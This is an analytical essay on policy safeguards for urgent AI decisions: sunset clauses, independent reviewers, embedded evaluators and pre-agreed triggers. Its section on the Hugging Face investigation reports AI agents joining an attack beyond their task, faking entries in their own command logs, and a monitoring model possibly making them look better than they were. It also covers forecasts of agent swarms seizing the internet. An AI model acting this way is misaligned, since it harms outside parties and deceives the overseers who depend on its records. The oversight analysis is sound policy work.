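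Kannegieter was therefore wrong about a limit that he presented as structural, but he may still be right that general AI won't arrive by 2027. He also argued that a delay of even ten years would make desperate measures, such as nationalising the laboratories, unnecessary, and that argument doesn't depend on the puzzles. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent general AI "effectively proven wrong". He went too far in the same direction, because no forecast for 2027 could have been proved wrong by then.

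Forecasts of AI's consequences have no comparable record, because the predicted dates for the largest ones haven't arrived. The damage an AI system does depends partly on who uses it, what it can access and how well others defend themselves, and forecasters who are good at predicting benchmark scores may have no special skill at predicting these.

### Claims that are still open

| Claim | When it can be judged | What would settle it |
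|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Early 2027 | An agreed definition of "powerful", then tests |
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Tests on isolated networks, or a real attack |
| Amodei and Aschenbrenner: AI as good as or better than people at almost all mental work | End of 2027 | Performance in real jobs |
| Authors of *AI 2027*: takeoff at the adjusted pace | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | Laboratories that no longer need human programmers |
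| Lin: China probably won't pass the leading American laboratories | January 2029 to January 2031 | Independent tests of both countries' models |
| China's plan, and its ambition as the 2021 commission described it | 2030 to 2031 | The same |
| Chaillan: no chance against China | 2036 to 2041 | Military strength, which is hard to measure |

Amodei's warning is the most pressing. He wrote in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If no such attack happens by the end of September 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he forecast only what a swarm could do, and the companies might have prevented an attack by taking his advice. Evaluators could test his forecast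 by giving the newest agents an isolated copy of a large network and measuring how much of it they capture.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has used the phrase "maybe a year". If this is a deadline, it would fall in 2027, but a year without a disaster couldn't refute it because "maybe" doesn't exclude any outcome. To make the claim testable, he would have to name an event and give it a probability.

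Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 shows how much a single missed date should count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a forecast, but puts the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%. Suppose Anthropic's own figure is 60%. If the date passes without powerful AI, Redwood will have given that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic 40%, so the result favours Redwood's forecast by a factor of about 2.4. If powerful AI arrives by then, the result favours Anthropic's forecast by a factor of ten.

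The *AI 2027* team guesses that even at the end of 2026 nobody will be able to say with high confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027. In July 2026 it proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The team's timelines had lengthened during 2025, but a takeoff a few years later than in the scenario would still come long before 2040. The revision therefore hardly weakens its case for a slowdown, though it does leave governments more time to negotiate one.

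### Why the record is hard to score

Warnings can change the outcomes they describe. Transformer traces the American chip controls of October 2022 partly to the commission Schmidt chaired and to people who had worked with it. If those controls kept China from taking the lead by 2025, the warnings may have helped prevent what they forecast.

For the 2025 deadline, this explanation is weak. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer in January 2025 that the controls had so far cut China's capacity for training models by only 10 to 15% and would need another year or two to have a substantial effect. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months to a lead, as the Institute for Progress figures imply, that cut would have set China back by less than a month. The rule is rough, and the controls also restricted chipmaking equipment, but China was more than a month behind. By the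 2030 and 2031 deadlines, the controls will have had much longer to work, so it may be impossible to tell whether the warnings were wrong or the response succeeded.

The rivalry claims are also less independent than they look. Schmidt made the first one and chaired the commission that made the next. CNAS based its 2017 warning on his speech, and The War Zone notes that Chaillan's conclusions broadly echoed the commission's. If they all relied on the same reading of China's plan, they repeated one mistake, and counting them separately would make people who warn about China look less reliable than they are.

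One claimant's record also does not transfer to another. Schmidt's dates came from a government document and Chaillan's verdict came from frustration with Pentagon management, while Amodei's warning about swarms rests on an incident that outsiders have investigated. A claimant's own successes may not transfer either. Amodei was right in 2025 about how far behind DeepSeek was, but he was measuring an existing gap and had access to unreleased American models. His warning that a swarm could take over the internet depends on forecasting the abilities of systems that nobody has built.

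## Expiry dates and independent review for hurried decisions

Nobody can check most urgent claims about AI until the predicted dates arrive, but legislators have to vote before then. Two safeguards can limit the damage if they act in haste and turn out to be wrong. A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it. In an independent review, people who neither made a decision nor gain from it examine the decision or the evidence behind it. Governments have used both for decades, mostly in responding to terrorism and disease, so there is a record of how they have worked.

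### How an expiry date moves the burden of proof

An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. In the United States they also need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters must instead win a new vote by its expiry date, and the law ends if either chamber does nothing.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the theory of temporary laws in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A temporary law is easier to pass because its opponents concede less, but harder to keep because its supporters have to pass it again. Legislators learn between the votes, and officials who want a renewal have a reason to tell them how the law is working. Gersen concludes that legislators responding to a newly recognised risk should presume in favour of temporary laws, because they know least and are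 most likely to overreact at the first vote.

In the waiting rule, an expiry date lowers M, the cost of a mistake, but only if people let mistaken measures lapse. Suppose a measure runs for T months at a time and a mistaken one has a chance q of renewal at each expiry. It then lasts on average

T / (1 − q).

If legislators renew a mistaken one-year measure half the time, it lasts two years on average. If they renew it nine times in ten, it lasts ten years on average.

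In the earlier example, a 3.9% monthly chance of the window closing justified skipping three months of deliberation when a mistake would do as much harm as missing the window. Suppose a mistaken measure does that much harm over ten years, and proportionally less if it ends sooner. If the measure expires after a year unless renewed, and legislators renew it half the time, it lasts two years on average. The expected harm falls to a fifth, and a monthly chance of 0.75% is enough to justify skipping deliberation. If they renew it nine times in ten, it lasts ten years on average, and the required chance is 3.9% again. A sunset clause is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence of urgency only when there is a real chance that the measure will end.

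### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to raise that chance. After a terrorist attack, the executive could use emergency powers for a week or two without the legislature's approval. A simple majority of legislators could then extend them for about two months. Under what he called a "supermajoritarian escalator", the next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. After about six months, a little over a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against another extension.

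The table shows where the escalator would have made a difference in real votes. It covers the US Patriot Act, which widened surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the UK Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

| Vote | In favour | Majority the escalator would require |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, House of Representatives, October 2001 | 84% | More than 50% |
| Patriot Act renewal, House, December 2005 | 59% | 80% |
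| Extension of remaining provisions, House, May 2011 | 62% | 80% |
| Coronavirus Act renewal, House of Commons, September 2020 | 93% | 80% |
| Coronavirus Act renewal, House of Commons, March 2021 | 86% | 80% |

Both American renewals would have failed under an 80% requirement, although members might have accepted something narrower to meet it. Both British renewals would have passed, because the main opposition party supported them. The escalator protects against a governing party that wants to keep its powers, but it does little when most legislators share the same fear.

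Ackerman's rule lets a determined minority end a measure that is still needed. If Congress imposed a slowdown on AI development under the rule, legislators close to the industry could end the slowdown after six months, even if it was working well.

Governments can also get around a strict rule. South Africa's constitution contains a version of the escalator. Parliament must approve any state of emergency that lasts more than 21 days, and every extension after the first needs a 60% vote. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it month by month, without a vote in parliament, until April 2022.

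### Surveillance, sanctions and a pandemic

Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. Congress renewed them several times, let them lapse for a day in 2015, and let them expire in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a bill to bring them back, but President Trump threatened a veto that May, and neither version became law. The expiry dates therefore ended two of the 16 provisions, more than 18 years after Congress passed the act.

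A renewal vote is a useful check only when it is well informed. In 2010 and 2011 Congress renewed the business-records power while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A federal oversight board then reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress used the next expiry date, in 2015, to end the bulk collection because of what the leak and the board's report had revealed.

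Expiry dates have worked less well under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a brief notice. President Carter declared one over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The Brennan Center for Justice counted more than 40 emergencies in force in 2025, many of them used as a legal basis for sanctions.

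The 1976 act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, a duty it ignored for four decades. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed their resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The yearly expiry formally puts the burden of proof on the president, who must renew an emergency to keep it going. But renewal takes only a signature, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop it over a veto.

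Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in less than a week. Most of its temporary powers were set to expire after two years, and during the debate the government agreed to a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep them. At these votes, MPs could only accept or reject the powers as a whole, and in September 2020 they had 90 minutes to debate them. By March 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service had found that police had wrongly brought every charge it reviewed under the act, but MPs still renewed the act by 484 votes to 76. That October they renewed it for the last time, without a formal vote.

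Ministers dropped some powers in the Coronavirus Act early, and most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022. The fixed limit worked better than the reviews. But ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a public health law from 1984, so voting down the act would have left the lockdown rules in place.

### Why renewal becomes routine

Officials who let a power lapse risk the blame for the next attack or outbreak, while hardly anyone blames them for a needless renewal. By the time a measure comes up for renewal, police forces, agencies and companies have also organised around it, so ending it looks like the risky choice. The people who know most about how it works usually want to keep it. Leaders can make refusal harder still by putting a renewal into a bill that legislators are afraid to reject. In 2019, for example, Congress extended the last Patriot Act powers in a law that kept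 the government funded.

Legislators can resist this by requiring separate votes on separate powers and by not letting the person who uses a power renew it alone. They can also arrange to receive outside evidence before the expiry date. In July 2014 the British Parliament took four days to pass a law that made phone and internet companies keep customers' records, after a European court had struck down the earlier rules. The law was due to expire at the end of 2016, and it required the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, then David Anderson, to examine all surveillance powers by spring 2015.

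Anderson's report, *A Question of Trust* (2015), recommended that judges approve warrants. The replacement law, passed a month before the old one expired, gave judges that role but also widened some of the state's powers. The expiry date produced a carefully considered law, though not a narrower one. It left more than two years for the work, and Anderson's report arrived 18 months before the deadline.

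### When the effects outlast the measure

An expiry date ends a permission but does not reverse what people did under it. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and no later vote can recall the copies. A one-year licence to publish weights is in practice permanent, so M is as large with the expiry date as without it. Chips sold abroad during a temporary relaxation of export controls also stay abroad.

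Other AI decisions can be only partly reversed. A company that offers a model only through its own service can switch it off, but rivals keep whatever they have distilled from it. A temporary exemption from safety testing ends on its date, but the models that companies trained under it may still be in use. A legislator who hears "it's only for a year" should ask what will remain after the year ends. If most of the possible harm would remain, any checking has to come before the decision.

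### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. One technology lobbyist, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, argued that in the race with China "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The president wanted to sign the bill by 4 July, which left little time to debate the AI provision on its own merits.

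The ten-year moratorium had an expiry date, but the date was too distant to work as a safeguard. If Congress had passed the same moratorium in 2015, it would have been in force during the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, and would have expired only in 2025. Gersen's case for temporary laws depends on legislators learning something and then voting again soon enough to use it. On AI, ten years is many times longer than legislators need to learn something useful.

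The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would also have reduced what Congress could learn. When some states regulate and others don't, Congress can compare the results. Without that comparison, the moratorium's supporters could have pointed out in 2035 that nobody had shown state regulation to be workable. Any state that wanted to act sooner would have needed an act of Congress, so the burden of proof would have been on the moratorium's opponents until it expired.

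China's lag was then well under a year, and a claim that the race would be decided soon could justify suspending state laws for a year or two at most. If supporters expected the contest to last ten years, there was time for hearings. They could fairly reply that companies plan data centres and products years ahead and need stable rules, but that is an argument for one national standard, which Congress could consider at its normal speed.

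Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed to cut it to five years, but she withdrew because she thought it could still block state laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Within a year, the White House again proposed overriding state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026.

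### Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws

The office that Anderson held grew out of the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which Parliament passed within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974. That act was temporary too, and Parliament kept renewing it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Ministers began asking outsiders to report on how the temporary act was working, and the job became a permanent post, now called the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation.

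The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer, usually a senior barrister who works part-time and keeps a private practice. Security clearance gives the reviewer access to secret documents and to the officials and police officers who use the powers. The reviewer reports every year, and the Home Secretary must put the report before Parliament.

The reviewer can criticise the way police use a power but cannot stop them from using it. Lord Carlile, who held the post from 2001 to 2011, complained repeatedly that police were misusing a power to stop and search people without suspicion. They kept using it until 2010, when the Home Secretary suspended it after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it. But Carlile's reports gave critics reliable evidence from someone who had seen the secret files. Congress had no such evidence when it renewed the business-records power in 2011.

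### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would give outsiders a similar view of AI companies. Evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access" would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

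On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit METR had employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

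Only METR has these terms. Evaluators on a lower tier see more than the public does and can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, make narrow checks and need approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of it and skilled enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model was only pretending to behave well.

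METR's publication rights were a recent concession. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers had meanwhile signed a letter demanding control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

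### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders had already tested a version of this at OpenAI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and methods.

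OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. OpenAI added one of the questions, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and its comments led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

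The investigators still learned a lot that OpenAI had reason to find embarrassing. The agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 90% of those active on the board during the attack soon joined it, although they realised it was outside their task and unethical. About 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

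About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question. The records were so long that the investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search and summarise them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs full records, staff interviews, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. Here its staff had nearly full records and interviewed nine researchers, but they could not run the main model or search the training data.

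### The White House Accord's auditor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, would spread outside review across the industry. Each company promises technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves.

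Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord's signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow question and publish the favourable answer. It could also publish nothing, since the accord, as Gan notes, does not require companies to release audit results. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but Desai's criticism is easy to check against the accord's text.

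| Reviewer | Chosen by | May see | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism law reviewer | Home Secretary | Secret documents, officials | A yearly report that must go to Parliament |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what risk staff see | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | Records and staff that OpenAI provided | Answers to agreed questions, after redaction |
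| Auditor under the accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these reviewers can halt a decision, a training run or a release. The board committee could presumably do so under the accord, but its members work for the company whose product they would delay.

### The case against self-chosen reviewers

Karpf thinks that embedded evaluators will fail without government backing. Bank supervisors have influence because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, but an AI company can end its arrangement whenever it likes. Karpf also sees a problem with pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join them. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before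 the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing.

The best evidence for this view comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

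METR is better protected than the Gujarat auditors were because it takes no fee from the companies it assesses, but it depends on them for access. According to The Indian Express, the METR and Redwood investigators acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

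A review probably isn't worthless just because the company chose the reviewer. Britain's Home Secretary chooses the reviewer of terrorism laws, yet reviewers have criticised Home Secretaries, because the law requires the review to continue and the report to reach Parliament even if the minister objects. Appointing outsiders doesn't guarantee independence either. Officials picked the outsiders on Team B, the 1970s panel that overestimated Soviet missiles, knowing that they thought the existing estimates were too mild. It matters more that the reviewed party can't end the review, narrow its questions or bury its findings, and METR relies on promises for those protections.

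Legislation could replace the promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now asks Congress for a frontier AI law that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing. Whether this answers Karpf depends on who would appoint and pay the evaluators. A public pool that assigned them by lot, as in Gujarat, would answer him best. The companies' objection about trade secrets carries some weight, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

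### Whether review fits inside the window

The Hugging Face investigators agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published four weeks later, on 26 August. Amodei warned of a swarm that could take over the internet in six to 12 months, and even six months would be enough time for several reviews of that length. The claim that there is no time for any review is warranted only if the window is a matter of weeks.

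Fast reviews miss things, though. The investigators first planned two days at OpenAI, but they went back in early August to settle questions about how the company had assembled the data, and again in the middle of the month for a fuller set (METR, 2026). They started with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, and ended with about 1,300. They write that each return substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report heavily.

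We can use the waiting rule to compare a fast review before acting with a full review afterwards. Suppose the window is closing at 4% a month and missing it causes a loss of 100. A mistaken act also causes a loss of 100, spread evenly over ten years. A three-month review would expose a mistake 10% of the time, and a one-month review would catch half of those mistakes. The table shows the average loss from each option.

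| Course | Act can be undone | Act can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, no review | 10 | 10 |
| Three-month review, then act | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| One-month review, then act | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Act at once, three-month review afterwards | 0.25 | 10 |

When an act can be undone, a full review afterwards is far better than the other options, because a mistake does harm for only three months. This assumes officials follow the findings, but even if they ignore half of them, the loss rises from 0.25 to about 5, which is still the lowest in the column. When an act can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights, a later review can only explain what went wrong. The quick review beforehand is then best if the window is closing at between about 3% and 5.7% a month. The full review beforehand is better if the window is closing more slowly, and acting at once is better if it is closing faster.

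This is also the strongest argument for embedded evaluators. Investigators spent much of the Hugging Face investigation learning how OpenAI's records were put together. Embedded evaluators would know a company's systems before an emergency, so they might find in one month what outsiders would find in three. In the example, that would cut the average loss from reviewing before acting to 3.5.

The same trade-off appeared in Washington in 2026, when the Trump administration drafted an order on government review of powerful AI models before their release. According to PPC Land, the draft allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it after the industry and David Sacks objected, and the order he signed in June allows 30. Whether the shorter review was a good choice depends on how much reviewers would have learned in the other 60 days, and on whether they start from nothing each time.

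Some decisions can't wait even 30 days, so regulators review them in stages. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two, according to Fortune (2026), which leaves the full investigation for later. Under Britain's 2016 surveillance law, a minister can issue an emergency warrant alone, but it lapses unless a judge approves it within three working days. The judge can also order officials to destroy what they collected, a remedy that wouldn't work for an AI model that strangers have already downloaded.

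## Triggers agreed in advance

Officials who have only four days to decide cannot wait for even a four-week review. They can deliberate beforehand, though, by agreeing on a trigger, which is a measurable condition that sets off a stated action.

Agreeing on triggers early reduces the risk of deliberating, as the waiting rule shows. If the chance of losing an option is 0.5% a month, three months of hearings carry a 1.5% chance of losing it. If senators hold the same hearings after the rate has risen to 10% a month, the chance is 26%. By settling now what evidence would justify a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, they can take the smaller risk and still act quickly later.

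Agreement is also easier to reach before anyone knows whom the trigger will hurt. A laboratory that agrees today to stop if its agents attack outsiders doesn't know whether its own agents or a rival's will do so first, so it has less reason to bend the rule in its favour. The drawback is that people are planning for an emergency they haven't seen, so the action they choose may not fit it.

### The five parts

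A town on a river might agree that if the water at the old bridge reaches six metres, as read by the weather service, the police will clear the riverside streets until the level has stayed below five metres for a day. That sentence contains everything a trigger needs:

- *What people measure:* the height of the water at the bridge.
- *Who measures it:* the weather service.
- *The threshold:* six metres.
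- *The action:* clearing the streets.
- *The condition that ends the action:* a day below five metres.

The gap between six metres and five keeps the police from emptying and refilling the streets each time the river moves by a few centimetres.

People tend to forget to set an ending condition, or they set one that nobody can meet. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a reported "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that officials would let Fable return once Anthropic had fixed the problem. By his account the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to repair insecure code, which any good programming model will do, so Anthropic could have complied only by making Fable bad at programming. Mowshowitz opposed the shutdown, and officials took the flaw more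 seriously than he did. If he is right about the flaw, the government set a condition that could never end the shutdown.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he had swine flu, the type scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, as the doctor Harvey Fineberg recalled in an interview with WNYC Studios. Fineberg and Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, later studied the government's response at the request of a new health secretary. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they blame officials for "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided".

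In March the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memorandum that gave the government two weeks to decide whether to vaccinate the whole population. He wanted manufacturers to make the vaccine and health departments to give the injections. President Ford announced the programme that month, Congress provided $135 million, and officials aimed to finish before December.

Only the manufacturing was urgent, because companies had to buy the eggs in which they grow the virus. Nobody had to decide in March whether to inject people in October. In the study's last chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials could and should have separated the two decisions. Sencer gained a tactical advantage by combining them, but this left everyone up to the president only two weeks to examine mass vaccination. Making vaccine that was never used would have wasted money, but injections could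 not be undone.

Russell Alexander, who sat on the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine and holding it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He raised this so mildly that colleagues remembered only "something about 'stockpiling'", according to a passage of the study reproduced on the blog Thingfinder (2024). He had also asked Sencer, in effect, what evidence would make officials change course and what the new course would be, but they never settled on an answer.

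The plan rested on many unstated assumptions, including that one dose per person would be enough and that manufacturers would need no new law to protect them from lawsuits. But field trials left doubts about children's doses, and a dispute over liability stalled the programme until Congress passed such a law. Congress passed it within a week, and Neustadt and Fineberg think it did so only because of a frightening outbreak of another illness, Legionnaires' disease.

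No second outbreak of swine flu appeared, but this didn't change the plan. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. They told Ford that one was possible and that its probability was unknown. Because he had no estimate to lower, the months without another outbreak gave him no reason to reconsider.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials suspended it on 16 December because their monitoring had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, an often paralysing and sometimes fatal illness. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Later estimates put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk is worth taking during a pandemic, but without one the vaccine has no benefit to offset it.

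Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have asked for the vaccine in March and made the start of vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They leave the other details open. State laboratories and the CDC could have confirmed the cases. Once they had found, say, 20 people outside Fort Dix who had caught the virus from one another, health departments would have begun vaccinating, starting with those at highest risk, and would have stopped if the vaccine was doing more harm than the flu. Under this rule, the government would have bought the vaccine but not given it to anyone.

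Flu can cross a country in weeks, however, and a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect anyone. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if swine flu had returned, but these officials were defending their own slowness. Vaccinating 200 million people in advance would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and perhaps 100 deaths. If a pandemic had even a 1% chance of coming, and a two-month delay would have led to more than 10,000 deaths, vaccinating early would have saved more people on average than waiting. That calculation was reasonable in March. It was much weaker by October, after months of the best flu surveillance ever attempted had found no second outbreak, but nobody had arranged to repeat the calculation.

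### Promises by AI companies

AI companies have written triggers for themselves. They test new models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, if the results pass a stated level.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

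Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same attitude in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself.

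Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when a pause was a distant possibility and the promise required no sacrifice. By 2026 the company was much closer to having to keep that promise. People agree on triggers in advance so that they will act even when acting has become difficult, and a company that can rewrite its trigger at that moment has committed itself to little. A notice period would help. If policy changes took effect only after a year, a company couldn't abandon a threshold it expected to cross in six months.

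In November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and alignment work fell short. The delay counts against the harshest reading of the February change. But it didn't come from a trigger agreed in advance, because no published threshold required it and nobody outside the company could have predicted or insisted on it.

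OpenAI has kept the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The top level for cyber abilities is Critical, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

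OpenAI says these limits make the release acceptable. A sceptic can reply that the company crossed its most serious threshold and had the product on sale the same week. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI must have adequate safeguards at the Critical level but decides for itself what is adequate. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, an exception much like the one Anthropic added. When a trigger has a precise threshold but only a vague description of what to do, the hardest decision still has to be made during the emergency.

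### When the measurement is in doubt

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up the company's own research. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called an overall speed-up of more than 2 times plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it.

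METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), Anthropic said in November that it met its threshold.

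The company could land just under the threshold without being dishonest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When the interval includes the threshold, a company can defend either answer, and it will usually prefer the one that requires less of it. A trigger should therefore specify what happens in that case. An action that is easy to undo can start as soon as the top of the interval passes the threshold, but an irreversible one should wait until the bottom does.

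People can also loosen a threshold to fit an event. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new swine flu, which turned out to be mild for most people. Two Canadian doctors, quoted in Inside Story, wrote that the WHO had recently dropped the requirements that a pandemic virus be completely novel and cause widespread severe disease, and that a virus then appeared "that fit the new pandemic definition – but not the old one". The WHO has denied changing its definition. The dispute would have been easier to settle if the WHO had kept its criteria in a dated document that recorded every amendment.

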